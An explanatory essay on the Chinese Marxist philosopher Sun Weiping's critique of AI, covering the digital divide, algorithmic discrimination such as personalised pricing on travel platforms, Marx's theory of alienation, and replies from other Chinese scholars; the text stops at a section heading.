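# Sun Weiping on algorithmic discrimination, the digital divide and social justice

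## Sun Weiping's starting points: value philosophy and Marx's idea of alienation

Sun Weiping (孙伟平, born 1966) is a Chinese Marxist philosopher who studies how artificial intelligence affects people and society. Sun makes two main criticisms of this technology. The first concerns the digital divide, in which it leaves some people out altogether because they have too little access, skill or money to be of use to it. The second concerns algorithmic discrimination, in which software can treat people unjustly when it judges them from data. Sun analyses both problems using a theory of value that Chinese philosophers developed from the 1980s onwards and Karl Marx's account of alienation, in which the things people make can come to control them.

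Sun is a distinguished professor at Shanghai University and a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. According to the speaker's biography in *The 49th Red Rock Lecture Series* (2024), from Chongqing University's School of Marxism, Sun was previously deputy head of the philosophy institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, and chief editor of the journal *World Philosophy*. Sun also chairs a professional committee for value philosophy. China's national social science fund supports Sun's research on AI as a major project (number 19ZDA018), whose title translates as "Marxist philosophical research on frontier questions in artificial intelligence". *论数字资本主义时代的消费异化* (2022), a paper from that project on the alienation of consumption under digital capitalism, explains what Sun means by alienation and what causes it.

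### Valuable for whom?

Value philosophy studies what value is, for whom something is valuable, and how people judge and realise value. Wu (2018), in *Chinese Philosophy of Value over the Past Four Decades*, traces the Chinese version to reflection on the Cultural Revolution and the needs of the reform period, and identifies a wide debate about the standard of truth as its immediate trigger. Li Deshun's *Value Theory* (2014) is the English edition of one of the school's main books, which began as a doctoral thesis in 1986. Its central claim is that value is a relation between a thing and a subject, and that the subject's condition decides whether the value is positive or negative. Li gives the example of floods and fires, which people call merciless although water and fire merely follow their natures. Whether they help or harm depends on the people who meet them and how.

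In the introduction to *Values of Our Times* (2013), a collection Li edited, Li holds that truth is the same for everybody while value is plural, because the subject may be a person, a group, a society or all of humankind. A sentence such as "this technology is good" is therefore incomplete unless we add whom it is good for.

A food-delivery app can serve as an illustration, though it is not one of Sun's. The program learns the fastest routes and shortens the time it allows for each order. The customer gets a hotter dinner, and the company fills more orders per hour. The rider, who loses pay for arriving late, has to cycle faster through traffic and skip breaks. The software is the same for all of them, and knowing more about the code would not settle whether it is good. A rider who orders dinner on a day off benefits from the same software that makes their job harder.

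Li distinguishes "subjectivity" from "subjectiveness", two words with nearly the same meaning in English. Subjectiveness covers only what goes on in a person's mind. Subjectivity covers the whole person as a social being, with circumstances, rights and responsibilities that exist whether or not the person is thinking about them. Li ties value to subjectivity, so value is not a matter of taste, and people can be mistaken about what is good for them.

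Sun's own chapter in the 2013 collection, "Value and Time", adds that no value stands above history. Sun argues that people create value through practical activity, in lives of limited length, and that the idea that God gave the world its value before humans arrived is a hypothesis for believers only. Sun treats time as the one resource that nobody can store or lend, and adopts Marx's description of exploitation as the theft of other people's labour time. On this account, employers who move factories to poorer countries are going where an hour of someone's life is cheap. The chapter also discusses the telephone, which saves time on sending messages but takes up hours in needless calls. Sun does not blame the invention, because technology "is in people's hands" and the subject decides whether and how to use it.

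A relational theory of value is good for showing who gains and who loses, but it does not establish whose loss should count. A company could accept the theory and still put its own interests first. Li therefore adds a separate principle, that different subjects deserve to be treated as equals. Sun does the same in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Social Justice from the Perspective of Value Philosophy* (2024), where the list of remedies begins with the demand to establish "the status of all people as value subjects". The moral argument depends mostly on this equality, which does not follow from the claim that value is a relation. The example of water and fire will not persuade anyone who rejects equality.

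Some Marxists think the whole school started from the wrong place. Lu Pinyue (2017), in *再论马克思的“价值定义”与马克思主义价值哲学之重建*, a paper on Marx's "definition of value", argues that the standard definition rests on a sentence about outside things meeting human needs, and that this sentence states a view Marx was attacking. Lu thinks the usefulness of things to people is a matter for science and engineering, and that philosophers should study value as Marx did in *Capital*, as a social relation between people that things carry. The objection has some force when the topic is injustice, because the delivery rider's real quarrel is with the company, not the app. Sun does address that quarrel, but through the theory of alienation.

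### Alienation, from the factory to the phone

In the dictionary definition that Sun adopts, alienation is a social phenomenon in which people's material and mental production, and its products, become an alien power that rules them. Marx described four forms of it in wage labour. Workers are alienated from the product, which belongs to the employer and makes the employer stronger. They are alienated from the activity of working, since it serves someone else's purposes, and they feel at ease only when it stops. They are alienated from what Marx called their species-being, the capacity for free and conscious making that sets humans apart, because work has become only a means of staying alive. And they are alienated from one another, because the alien power that confronts the worker is another person, the owner of the product. Sun reads the four forms as a sequence from the surface inwards.

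Sun applied the idea to AI in a 2020 Chinese-language paper, published in English as *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (2022). Sun calls a society "intelligent" when intelligent systems have become its basic technical support. Sun argues that people built these systems but are turning into the "vassals" and "slaves" of a system that runs at high speed. Machines also take over work, so the "digital poor", people for whom the economy has little use, lose the opportunities and worth that work gave them. As robots come closer to human abilities, it also becomes harder to say what a human being is.

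Sun's paper on consumption moves from labour to shopping and scrolling, and its four complaints closely parallel Marx's four forms of alienation. Buyers chase the status a brand signals and lose sight of what they need the product for. Easy credit and constant upgrades speed up consumption until buyers no longer control its pace. Recommendation software uses records of people's past behaviour to choose for them, which weakens the self-direction that Sun considers part of being human. Online contact crowds out time together in person, while platform owners watch and steer that contact.

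Marx's worker was unhappy at work, whereas Sun concedes that digital consumers feel at ease when they are consuming and lost when they have left their phones at home. Sun still calls them alienated, on the grounds that capital has manufactured the needs they enjoy satisfying. Li's distinction is useful here, although Sun does not invoke it in the paper. If value depends on people's real situation rather than on what they feel, Sun can call some of these needs false even when users are content.

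A drawback of this view is that someone other than the user has to say which needs are real. Some of Sun's examples are convincing, such as teenagers who press their parents to buy a full set of Apple products that the family cannot afford. But Sun gives no test for telling a false need from a new one. A need cannot be false just because it is new, since Sun also holds that healthy consumption produces new and higher needs, and that these help people develop.

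### The two logics

Sun blames all this on two drives, which reinforce each other under private ownership. The "logic of capital" is the drive of privately owned capital to grow by expanding. Marx saw it tearing down every local barrier to trade. Sun argues that, with digital technology, it now reaches into people's bodies, desires and feelings, and turns consumers into another means of making profit. The "logic of technology" is the tendency of technical systems to develop toward efficiency and a rational structure of their own, and to exclude, deliberately or not, places and people that have no practical value to them.

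The logic of technology is the harder of the two to define. Sun's main example is a worldwide network that links the "useful people" of rich countries, cities and wealthy districts and shuts out those with little spending power. But it is markets that select people by spending power. An engineer who cared only about efficiency would have no particular reason to prefer rich users. A remote village would be a better example, because connecting it costs more per person no matter who owns the cables. Sun's example shows capital working through technology but leaves open whether technology has a logic of its own.

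If technology has no such drive, changing who owns it might solve the problem, but if it does, publicly owned systems would still exclude people who do not fit. Sun addresses both possibilities by calling for an end to capitalist private property, as well as ethical review of algorithms and penalties for those responsible for harmful ones.

Sun's view also changed here, or at least the emphasis did. In 2013 Sun thought it illogical to blame the telephone for wasted hours. By 2022 Sun thought technology had a structure and bias of its own, and in the 2024 paper Sun writes that algorithms are not "value-neutral". These positions are compatible if the subject who decides how to use a technology is now its owner rather than its user. Sun comes close to this view in saying that private ownership magnifies the independence of digital technology.

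Wang Shuixing's 2022 paper *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”*, whose title refers to a "new confirmation" of human nature, keeps the "new alienation" theory's criticism of capital but rejects the rest. Wang groups the theory with the singularity and the "useless class" as doomsday talk. In Wang's view, the alienation that does exist has its social root in the capitalist use of AI, while AI itself displays and enlarges human creative power. This is close to what Sun wrote about the telephone. But Wang's optimism also rests on a forecast that AI can replace ordinary labour without replacing people or causing absolute unemployment, and no reading of Marx can settle whether that forecast is right.

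### The basic terms

Sun defines an algorithm as a program that uses data as its basic resource to complete a task. Computer scientists use the word more widely, for any exact series of steps, such as long division. But Sun's definition fits the systems that raise concerns about fairness. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the typical case, in which a data scientist has records of employees who succeeded, prisoners who reoffended after release or borrowers who repaid their loans, and must develop an algorithm to predict new cases.

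Automated decision-making starts when such a prediction determines what happens to a person, with little or no human judgement in the individual case. For example, a bank's program may reject a loan application without anyone at the bank reading it.

Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified unequal treatment of people that arises from the design, data or use of an algorithm. A lender that turns away people who cannot repay also treats applicants unequally, but with justification. Meng (2022), in *From Algorithm Bias to Algorithm Discrimination*, insists that bias and discrimination are separate problems. A program could, for instance, be biased because its errors fall more heavily on one group, yet not discriminate because nobody acts on them. Chinese writers also disagree about how new the problem is. Sun calls algorithmic discrimination more extensive, more precisely targeted and better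 hidden than the familiar kind. Mao and Guo (2026), in *迈向算法正义* ("Towards Algorithmic Justice"), see it as a reflection of old social problems, not a new form of inequality caused by technical faults. Both views could be right, since algorithms may make an old prejudice more harmful by targeting people more accurately.

The digital divide is unequal access to digital and intelligent technology, and unequal ability to use it and benefit from it. Someone with a fast connection can therefore still be disadvantaged. The applicant whom the bank's program misjudges was at least able to apply, while a person without a smartphone may never reach the application form.

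Sun's argument runs through the following texts:

- 2013: "Value and Time", the chapter on value as something that people create in history.
- 2020: *人工智能与人的新“异化”*, on AI and the new alienation, in issue 12 of *中国社会科学* (*Social Sciences in China*). The English version followed in 2022.
- 2022: the paper on consumption, in issue 1 of *马克思主义研究* (*Studies on Marxism*).
- 2023: a paper on new relations between humans and machines, which Shanghai University's School of Marxism, in its newsletter *半月志* (2023), dates to 15 May.
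- April 2024: a lecture at Chongqing University, the subject of the School of Marxism's report *"Labor" of Intelligent Systems and Its Social Consequences* (2024).
- 2024: the paper on algorithmic discrimination and social justice, in English, in issue 4 of *Frontiers of Philosophy in China*.
- 2025: a paper on the basic contradiction of society in the intelligent age, in issue 3 of *中国社会科学*, according to the Shanghai school's *半月志* (2025).

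## 2020 to 2022: the digital divide and the people left out

Sun's account of the digital divide begins with jobs rather than internet connections. In the 2020 paper on alienation, Sun argues that as machines replace work, the "digital poor" lose what work gave them. Sun adds that the global economic and social system excludes these people, and that their existence becomes "empty and absurd".

### From lost work to exclusion

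Some later Chinese writing on jobs supports the first step. *怎样看待AI就业冲击* ("How to view AI's shock to employment"), a Chinese essay that the Washington think tank CSIS published with an English translation, argues that AI differs from earlier causes of "technological unemployment" because it can replace almost every profession. Caixin Global's *Preparing for the Inevitable Shock of AI* (2026) is more cautious and does not expect simple mass joblessness. It describes effects that arrive in phases and fall unevenly, with new jobs appearing as old ones go, and reports that knowledge-intensive white-collar workers suffer first.

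That last point is awkward for Sun, because losing work and being digitally poor are different conditions. A financial analyst who loses a job to software still owns a good phone, knows how to use it and probably has savings. An elderly farmer who has never touched a smartphone can be digitally poor without having lost any work to a machine. Unemployment leads to digital poverty only if it lasts long enough to use up a person's money and skills.

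AI can also exclude people without causing mass unemployment. In *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*, Yang argues that AI reduces the demand for labour, holds down wages and shrinks workers' share of income. Yang calls this the "capital bias" of AI. If Yang is right, people who keep their jobs can still end up with less to spend, and Sun thinks the digital economy leaves out people with little to spend.

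### Why exclusion is not exploitation

In Marx's account, workers produce more value than they receive in wages, and the employer keeps the difference. An employer who exploits workers also needs them, and loses money if they stop work together. Unions get much of their power from this. People without jobs have no labour to withhold, and higher wages don't help them.

According to the School of Marxism, Chongqing University, Sun said in an April 2024 lecture that technological unemployment would increasingly marginalise ordinary workers, including the "less exploitable" and the "digitally disenfranchised". Marxists want to end exploitation, but Sun's point seems to be that people can be even worse off than the exploited.

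Marx called the unemployed a reserve army whose presence holds down the wages of employed workers, so they remain useful to employers. Sun's digital poor would lose even this function if machines did the work so cheaply that no employer would hire these people at a wage they could live on.

Wang Shuixing thinks Marx's theory rules out the complete replacement of workers as a class. In *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (2021), a paper on AI and the labour theory of value, Wang argues that human labour is the only source of value and that AI creates none. On this theory profit comes from unpaid labour, so an economy without workers would have no profit. Workers are also the people who buy the goods. Wang adds that accepting the complete replacement of human labour means denying Marx's theory of value, and with it the foundations of Marxism.

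I don't think anyone can settle what machines will be able to do by pointing out that the answer would embarrass a theory.

A reader less attached to the labour theory of value could reject the theory instead of accepting the argument's conclusion. Even if capital always needs workers, it doesn't need any particular person. An economy could employ a billion people and still have no work for a 55-year-old machinist in a town whose only factory has closed.

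Exclusion also harms people in a way that money may not repair. Sun says that labour gave people worth as well as opportunities, so a benefit payment could replace a lost wage without restoring that worth. The harm depends on what else a person has. Many pensioners have no job and do not find life absurd, but they usually have a reliable income and a recognised place in society. Sun's claim is more convincing for a 30-year-old who has neither.

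### Outside the network and inside it

The 2022 paper on consumption shifts the focus from workers to users. Besides poor districts that global networks bypass, Sun describes people who live close to others but cannot join them online because of income, age, occupation or education. Sun calls these people "technology-blind" or digitally poor. To give an example that is not Sun's, a grandmother at the dinner table may be in this position while everyone around her is looking at a phone.

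Sun describes a dilemma in which people who refuse digital life, or cannot adapt to it, become "marginal people", while those who take part can hardly escape manipulation by platform owners. Firms collect users' data without paying for it, under agreements that look like informed consent. Sun regards this consent as partly forced, because anyone who refuses cannot log in. *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* (2022), by Sun's Shanghai University colleague Xiao Feng, counts some of what users do on platforms as work and calls it "consumptive free labour".

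The dilemma makes no distinction between people who choose to delete an app and people who cannot read the screen, though the difference is important. That difference shrinks as more of ordinary life moves onto platforms, because people who refuse to use them lose more. If the only way to book a doctor is through an app, someone who objects to its terms is nearly as stuck as someone without a phone.

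The same person can be both excluded and exploited. Sun notes, quoting the geographer David Harvey, that everyone, including workers and students, can now get consumer credit. Some of these loans are predatory, and borrowers must work for years to repay them. Lenders may therefore want customers who can't find work. This weakens the idea that the poor are of no use to the system, but being useful in this way hardly improves their situation.

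### Who holds the data, and is the gap growing?

Sun disagrees with the writers Jeremy Rifkin and Paul Mason, who expected sharing and collaborative production to replace competition and monopoly. Sun thinks a tiny number of very rich capitalists have won instead, while small business owners and most ordinary people face elimination. As evidence, Sun cites the soaring market value of Microsoft, Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon, which together control search engines, phones, social networks, online shopping and operating systems.

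Share prices are good evidence that ownership is becoming more concentrated, but they provide little evidence about access. Sun claims that networks increasingly exclude the digital poor, but the 2022 paper gives no figures on how many people are online or how that number has changed. There is also reason to expect the opposite, because a platform funded by advertising earns little from a poor user but spends very little to add one.

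A count of internet users would measure only access, but the digital divide also covers skills and benefits. Millions of people could come online while the gap between them and the platforms' owners widens, and a student with a free chatbot may learn less from it than one with a good school and a tutor. Sun's claim of a widening gap is more plausible for benefits than for connections. Testing it would require comparing how the incomes, education and health of poorer and richer users change over time.

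Sun sees a similar gap between countries. Rich capitalist countries moved first in the internet, digital technology and AI. They charge countries lower down the production chain high prices for chips and software platforms, and justify those prices by citing cost, risk and intellectual property. Sun proposes training more scientists and engineers, making breakthroughs in big data, chips and operating systems, and building a new international economic order.

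Chen Jian's *人工智能时代数字殖民主义的生成原因与中国应对* (2025), a paper on "digital colonialism", makes the stronger claim that AI will benefit humanity if China leads its development and widen the gap between North and South if Western powers do. A second supplier of chips would probably help poorer countries bargain. But a Chinese firm that sells abroad for profit has the same reason as an American one to skip customers who cannot pay, so Sun's theory gives little support to Chen's contrast between China and the West.

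### Sun's remedies

Sun's economic remedies start from the fact that many people can use the same data at once. Sun thinks this should have been the basis for a new form of ownership, but private firms have kept the data for themselves. Sun therefore proposes property rules under which people jointly build, hold and share digital technology and data, with a central database backed by the state.

Such a database could weaken the largest firms, because a small company or a public hospital could use records that only a platform holds today. It would do less for the digital poor, who leave few records. Users would still be watched. Sun warns in the same paper that politicians can use leaked private data to learn what people want, and use that knowledge to compete with one another. Sun asks for stronger data protection and for a government in the hands of the people, but proposes specific limits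 on holding, analysing and using data only for private capital, not for the state.

Two further remedies would give people a share of the money made from data. The first would give individuals basic shares in public data capital, which would pay them income at the stage of "primary distribution", alongside wages and profits. The second would tax digital firms on data and redistribute part of their profits to everyone who produces data.

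Whether these payments narrow the gap depends on who qualifies. Suppose a village of ten people has 1,000 yuan to share, and eight of them are equally active online while two have no phone. If the village pays people according to the data they produce, the eight get 125 yuan each and the two get nothing, so the gap widens. If it pays everyone equally, each person gets 100 yuan. The cash difference between the two groups stays the same, although 100 yuan matters more to the poorer people, and all ten gain relative to the firm that paid the tax.

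Sun's wording suggests the worse version. The shares go to "consumers" and the tax benefits "all data producers", terms that poorly describe people the digital economy has passed over. The word "basic" suggests an equal minimum share, which Sun could easily extend to every resident. But the justification would then have to change. A firm owes a payment for data to the people who supplied it, whereas a payment to everyone rests on the principle that all people count equally. Sun already holds that principle, so this seems like a change Sun could accept.

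The same problem affects Sun's proposal to use big data and AI to find out what people need and to make goods to order. Sun reasonably complains that investors put large sums into online games while less profitable necessities go unmade. But a planner who works from digital records will not see the needs of people who have no such records, so someone would have to go and ask them what they need.

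Sun also calls for lifelong learning, so that consumers understand digital products better and can use them to improve themselves. This is the remedy that deals most directly with unequal skills. It would help the farmer who cannot use a smartphone, provided that someone pays for the lessons and the phone, but it would do much less for the financial analyst, who lost the job despite already having the skills.

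### If private ownership stays

Sun presents these measures as more than ordinary reforms. The paper says that capitalist private ownership must be abolished before new forms of ownership and distribution are possible, and that digital capitalism will never disappear by itself.

A reader who rejects this premise can still accept much of what Sun proposes. A parliament can pass a data tax and a tax office can collect it, and the tax makes most sense while there are still profitable firms to tax. Individual shares could take the form of a public investment fund. Alaska, which is not Sun's example, already pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Public training doesn't require a revolution either. The reader would have to give up common ownership of the main platforms and the attempt to plan production around need.

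A defender of Sun would reply that the reforms would not last, because owners who still controlled the platforms would pass the tax on to users or lobby to abolish it. That is a real risk, but the outcome depends on politics and could differ between countries.

Liu Haijun's *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* (2021), a paper on AI and Marx's *Capital*, gives a clearer argument for the premise. Liu says that AI reduces the labour that production needs and could give everyone more free time, but that private ownership separates workers from the means of production and so leaves them unemployed, as a "useless class". If a new machine halves the work in a factory with 100 workers, for example, the owner can dismiss 50 people or let all 100 work half the hours for the same pay. An owner who competes on cost will usually choose dismissal. Liu concludes that only public ownership can solve the problem, but the example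 supports a weaker conclusion, since a law on working hours or a strong union could also change the owner's decision.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee a better result. In *数字时代人的现代化困境及破解路径* (2025), a paper on human modernisation in the digital age, Chen Yongyuan acknowledges gaps in job protection under socialism but attributes them to the present stage of development rather than to a fault in the system. This may be true, but Chen would need to say how long that stage can last before the gaps count as evidence against the system.

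### Wang Shuixing's objection

Wang makes a similar appeal to time in the 2022 paper on AI as a "new confirmation" of human nature. Wang cites Sun's 2020 paper twice, first to identify the "new alienation" theory and later beside the remark that such alienation is only an episode in the advance of history. In Wang's view, AI takes over dull and exhausting labour and frees people for work that needs imagination, feeling and intuition. Marx wrote that the hand mill gives you feudal society and the steam mill gives you industrial capitalism, and Wang adds that the "intelligent mill" will produce socialism and communism.

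Wang disagrees with Sun less than it first appears. Wang says that AI will not make workers "superfluous people", but also that it does so under the logic of capital. These statements are consistent only if the outcome depends on the social system, which is also what Sun says in 2022. In the consumption paper, Sun also credits digital technology with a great increase in productive power. That paper appeared in the first issue of *马克思主义研究* for 2022. Wang's reply to Sun's older paper appeared in the second issue and does not mention the consumption paper. Wang's criticism fits the 2020 abstract better, since the abstract describes AI itself as turning into an alien force and does not mention capital. Still, the phrase "new alienation" does not imply blaming the machines, since Xiao Feng uses it while blaming the capitalist use of technology.

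They still disagree about whether technology inherently tends to exclude people, and about whose point of view to take. Wang considers what AI does for humankind over the whole of history, while Sun looks at its effects on the people who lose out. A period that is short in human history can last someone's whole working life. Wang also lists the gig economy among the new forms of work that enrich human life, but many delivery riders would disagree.

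### The view after 2022

Sun's 2024 lecture cast doubt on Wang's hope that creative work would remain human. According to the School of Marxism, Sun described intelligent systems as "primary agents in cultural production", citing poetry and music, and argued that they develop by entirely different rules from human abilities. If this is right, people who lose routine jobs cannot count on moving into creative ones. Caixin Global's report that white-collar workers suffer first supports the same conclusion.

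The remedies in the lecture were milder than those of 2022. Sun called for recognising the value and rights of labour, reforming education, and having people and machines work together in harmony. The school's report mentions neither data shares nor the end of private ownership, but it is a short news item about a talk on labour, so the omission is weak evidence that Sun had changed position. The 2020 paper had already called for people and machines to evolve together, so their cooperation was not a new theme.

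Sun said that automation would inevitably bring a surge in structural unemployment, which arises when workers' skills no longer match the available jobs. Education can help by retraining workers, but it helps much less if machines learn the new skills first, as Sun's own examples of poetry and music suggest they might.

In 2025 Sun returned to the larger theory in *智能时代的社会基本矛盾与社会发展动力*, the paper on society's basic contradiction. In Marxist theory, this contradiction is the conflict between a society's productive powers and its economic relations, including ownership, and between its economic base and its political and legal institutions. Marxists traditionally expect this conflict to bring about the change in ownership that Sun's 2022 remedies require.

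## 2022 to 2024: how algorithms come to discriminate

Platforms can also be unjust to people who have a phone and money to spend. Sun describes how this happens in the 2022 paper on consumption. A platform collects records of what its users do, under terms they can hardly refuse. Its software turns the records into a profile of each user, which Sun calls a "data portrait", and the platform treats users differently according to their profiles. Users often do not know that their data has leaked, and they know even less about the rule the software applies to them.

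Sun's example is what Chinese consumers call 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regular customers". This is personalised price discrimination, in which sellers use data about customers to charge them different prices for the same thing, often charging loyal customers more.

### Two prices for one room

A hypothetical example, not taken from Sun, shows why a platform would do this. A hotel room costs a booking platform 300 yuan. A loyal user would pay up to 480 yuan for it, and a user who compares prices on several apps would pay up to 400. If the platform has to set a single price, it earns the most at 400, because both users book and it makes 100 yuan from each, or 200 in total. At 480 it would lose the second user and earn only 180. If it has a profile of each user, it can charge the first 480 and the second 400, and earn 280. The extra 80 yuan comes entirely from the loyal user,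 who pays more for an identical room.

Personal prices don't always work out this badly. If the loyal user would pay up to 520 yuan, the most profitable single price is 520, because one sale at a profit of 220 earns more than two at 100 each. The comparison shopper then goes without a room. With personal prices, that person can book for 400, and the loyal user still pays 520.

This defence is strongest when people with less money get the lower price. But what people will pay also depends on how well they can search for a lower price. The software may classify an elderly traveller who knows only one app as willing to pay 480 yuan. The digital divide can therefore make the people it disadvantages pay more, which connects Sun's two criticisms of technology.

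Students also pay less than other people for the same thing, and few people object. A cinema announces its student price, and the reason for it is obvious. The loyal hotel guest, however, cannot see the pricing rule and probably believes that loyalty earns a discount.

Detailed data makes personalized pricing much more profitable. *携程认了51亿罚单，但杀熟的算法还在替你定价* (听风译码, 2026), an article on the travel platform Ctrip, cites research on Netflix by the economist Benjamin Shiller. Personal prices based on traditional demographic data would raise profit by 0.3%, and those based on browsing history by 14.55%. The article also reports that Shanghai's consumer council accused Ctrip of charging more to loyal users who need to travel and take little notice of price.

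In a Fudan University survey cited by 听风译码, more than 60% of users of online travel platforms suspected that this had happened to them. Their suspicion is weak evidence, because hotel prices also change for ordinary reasons. *算法孿生*, an HKU Business School article on pricing algorithms, describes a court case that is better evidence. In 2021 a court in Zhejiang supported a Ctrip "diamond member" whom the platform had charged twice the hotel's actual price.

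Testing for the practice is difficult. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), in *“手机越贵打车越贵”？*, examined a rumour that people with expensive phones pay more for taxis. A reporter used the same account on a new iPhone 17 and an Honor phone from 2018. Basic fares on the taxi app Didi were the same on both. On the travel app Qunar, one flight cost 1,039 yuan on the iPhone and 1,030 on the older phone, where the discount was larger. But the reporter had just reinstalled the apps on the older phone, and Qunar also displayed an offer for new customers there. The nine-yuan difference may therefore have resulted from the reinstallation rather than the type of phone.

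### Where the bias comes from

In the abstract of the 2024 paper, Sun moves from pricing to automated decisions in general. Sun denies that algorithms are "value-neutral" and names five possible sources of discrimination: the designer's standpoint, the origin and accuracy of the data, the values built into the algorithm, the conduct of those who act on it, and the system's own evaluations and decisions. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from Sun.

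Designers choose a program's goal. Engineers who set a pricing program to earn as much as possible from each guest may never think about loyalty, but the program will learn that loyal guests pay more. Designers also choose which data the program may use. 商傳媒's *個人數據淪為加價工具 美調查揭逾250家企業用演算法差別定價* (2026) reports that the dating app Tinder agreed to pay $60.5 million to settle a case over higher subscription prices for older users. The settlement does not prove the claim, but a program can price by age only if it has users' ages or data that reveals them.

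Yan Ruifeng (2023), in *算法设计伦理治理的立场、争论与对策*, traces the ethical problems of algorithm design to the differing ethical standpoints of designers. This explanation focuses heavily on people who often follow instructions. If managers asked for the extra profit, they should be held responsible before the engineers are.

Data can cause discrimination without anyone intending it. *算法偏误的公共治理* (Gu Xin and Guo Fenglin, 2025) lists poor representation of some social groups and higher recognition errors among the problems of algorithmic decisions. Suppose a company trains a face-recognition program on 1,000 photographs, 950 of people from a majority and 50 of people from a minority. One version of the program gets 2% of the majority and 40% of the minority wrong, for a total of 39 errors (19 plus 20). Another version gets 5% of each group wrong, for a total of 50 errors. A training process that minimizes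 only total errors will produce the first version, even though it gets far more of the minority wrong.

This is a better example of Sun's "logic of technology" than the network that links rich districts. The mistakes can happen without anyone being prejudiced or profiting from them, and a public hospital that trained a program in the same way would get the same result. Responsibility falls on whoever collected the photographs and whoever decided to count only the total number of mistakes.

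Accurate data can be just as harmful. If a firm promoted few women for twenty years, a program trained on its records will rate women as poor prospects even if the records are entirely correct. Some people are missing from the records altogether. Bai Huiren and Guo Zhuorui argue in *当代社会科学研究中的解释非正义* that social scientists who trust big data too much marginalize disadvantaged people in the ideas a society uses to understand itself. Sun's digital poor are clearly at risk of this.

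The values built into an algorithm overlap with the designer's standpoint, but they can outlast the designer. In the Didi test, for example, the app's first screen on the iPhone highlighted a premium car at 101.5 yuan as "recommended for this order", although the app also offered a shared ride at 30 yuan. A recommendation depends on some measure of a good ride, which may suit the company better than the passenger.

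Chatbots acquire values less directly. *The Alignment of Values* (2025) describes a common method in which people rank a model's answers and developers use the rankings to train a second model that predicts human preferences. If the rankers prefer formal language, the finished chatbot may treat dialect as a mistake. Responsibility would naturally fall on the company that chose and instructed the rankers.

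Sun's fourth source of discrimination is the people who act on an algorithm's output. If a program ranks 200 job applicants, the ranking affects their prospects only when a manager uses it, for example by interviewing only the top 20. Meng Lingyu places discrimination at this point, when people blindly obey a biased result, and holds both developers and users responsible. Tian and Zheng (2026), in *Algorithmic Discrimination in Labor and Its Juridical Governance*, likewise count the employer's adoption of a flawed decision among the elements of discrimination at work, along with the discriminatory output and the harm to the worker. Sun's wording, "the behavioral tendency of specific value subjects", could also cover ordinary users, whose clicks become data for the next round of training.

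Finally, some software keeps learning while people use it. A pricing program could try a higher price on a few guests, record who still books, and then raise the price for similar guests, without anyone having written a rule about loyalty. Meng Lingyu argues that we can trace even this discrimination to people, which seems right, since someone chose to let the program experiment on customers.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination* (Xu Liying, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports a series of experiments in which people wanted less punishment when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, because they thought the algorithm had less free will. They are probably right about its free will, but there is a danger that they forget to ask who was running the algorithm.

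### How new is it?

In the 2024 abstract, Sun also calls algorithmic discrimination more "extensive, diversified, accurate, targeted, concealed, and 'cunning'" than familiar discrimination. Several of these are differences only of degree. Market traders have always sized up their customers, and Britain's financial regulator reported in 2018 that insurers charged loyal customers high premiums even when their risk had not risen, according to HKU Business School. Software lets firms do this to more people and guess more accurately. 商傳媒 reports a Consumer Reports finding that price differences on the grocery app Instacart could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, and says Instacart has since removed the pricing tool.

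An algorithm's extra reach, if great enough, can still change a person's situation completely. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced bank clerk can try another branch, but has nowhere else to go if every bank uses the same biased program.

The diversity of the targets looks more like a difference in kind. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, has said that retailers use details as small as the movement of a mouse cursor to set prices. People who pay more because of how they move a mouse have no name for their group and no way of finding one another, so they cannot compare experiences and campaign together as women or migrants can.

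Accuracy is an awkward item on Sun's list, because Sun also names inaccurate data as a cause of discrimination. Both can cause it, but in different ways. The face-recognition program treats people unfairly because it has too little data about them, so more data would help. The hotel platform treats its loyal guest unfairly because it has too much data about that guest, and more would make the problem worse.

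Shopping apps can hide both what other users are charged and why a price changes. App users see only their own price, without the shared price label that shoppers see in a store. In 钛媒体's *携程51亿罚单之外的问题* (2026), a customer describes a Ctrip room that cost 568 yuan for Wednesday and 979 yuan for Thursday, but booking both nights together cost more than the two prices combined. Changing demand, membership levels or coupons could each have explained the prices, but the customer could not confirm any of them.

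Even the engineers may be unable to explain a result. A landlord who rejects a tenant out of prejudice has a reason and might admit it, but a large neural network's decision may have no reason that a person could state. This is probably the strongest argument that algorithmic discrimination differs in kind from human discrimination. However, while software hides discrimination from its victims, it can make it easier for an inspector to prove. An inspector with access to the program can submit 10,000 applications that differ in one detail and count the rejections, which nobody can do with a landlord.

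"Cunning" is the weakest of the six, and Sun puts the word in quotation marks. When a firm stops changing its base prices and varies its discounts instead, any cunning is the firm's, not the algorithm's. The word could also shift blame from the firm to the algorithm, since Xu Liying and colleagues found that people wanted more punishment for an algorithm when it seemed more human.

### Old inequality in a new machine

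Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on parts of Sun's account, though neither appears to be directed at Sun. Mao and Guo do not mention Sun in their abstract, and none of Xu Meng's 36 references is to Sun.

Mao and Guo see algorithmic discrimination as a reflection of old social problems. They trace it to inherited social discrimination, obstacles to correcting algorithms, hidden value preferences and vested interests, and think it blocks people from rising in wealth, power and prestige. Much of this is compatible with the view of Sun, who also blames values and interests.

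Their explanation works very well for the firm that promoted few women, but less well for the minority in the photographs. A group can be rare in the data because it is poor or simply because it is small, like the speakers of an island dialect. The program would fail such a small group even if nobody had ever mistreated it. The loyal hotel guest also need not belong to a historically mistreated group, although the wish to overcharge such guests is old.

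Other writers give technology a larger role. Fan and Meng (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Fairness Computing*, say that the root cause has gradually shifted from bias in society to bias in data and models. Tian and Zheng call algorithmic discrimination in the workplace a new form of discrimination. They trace it to the combination of capital's logic with technical power, which is very close to Sun's explanation. Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Algorithmic Injustice*, take a middle position and find two kinds of root cause, one of them in the technology itself. The examples above favour this position, because some of the harm comes from old inequality and some would arise without it.

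### Is bias a moral fault?

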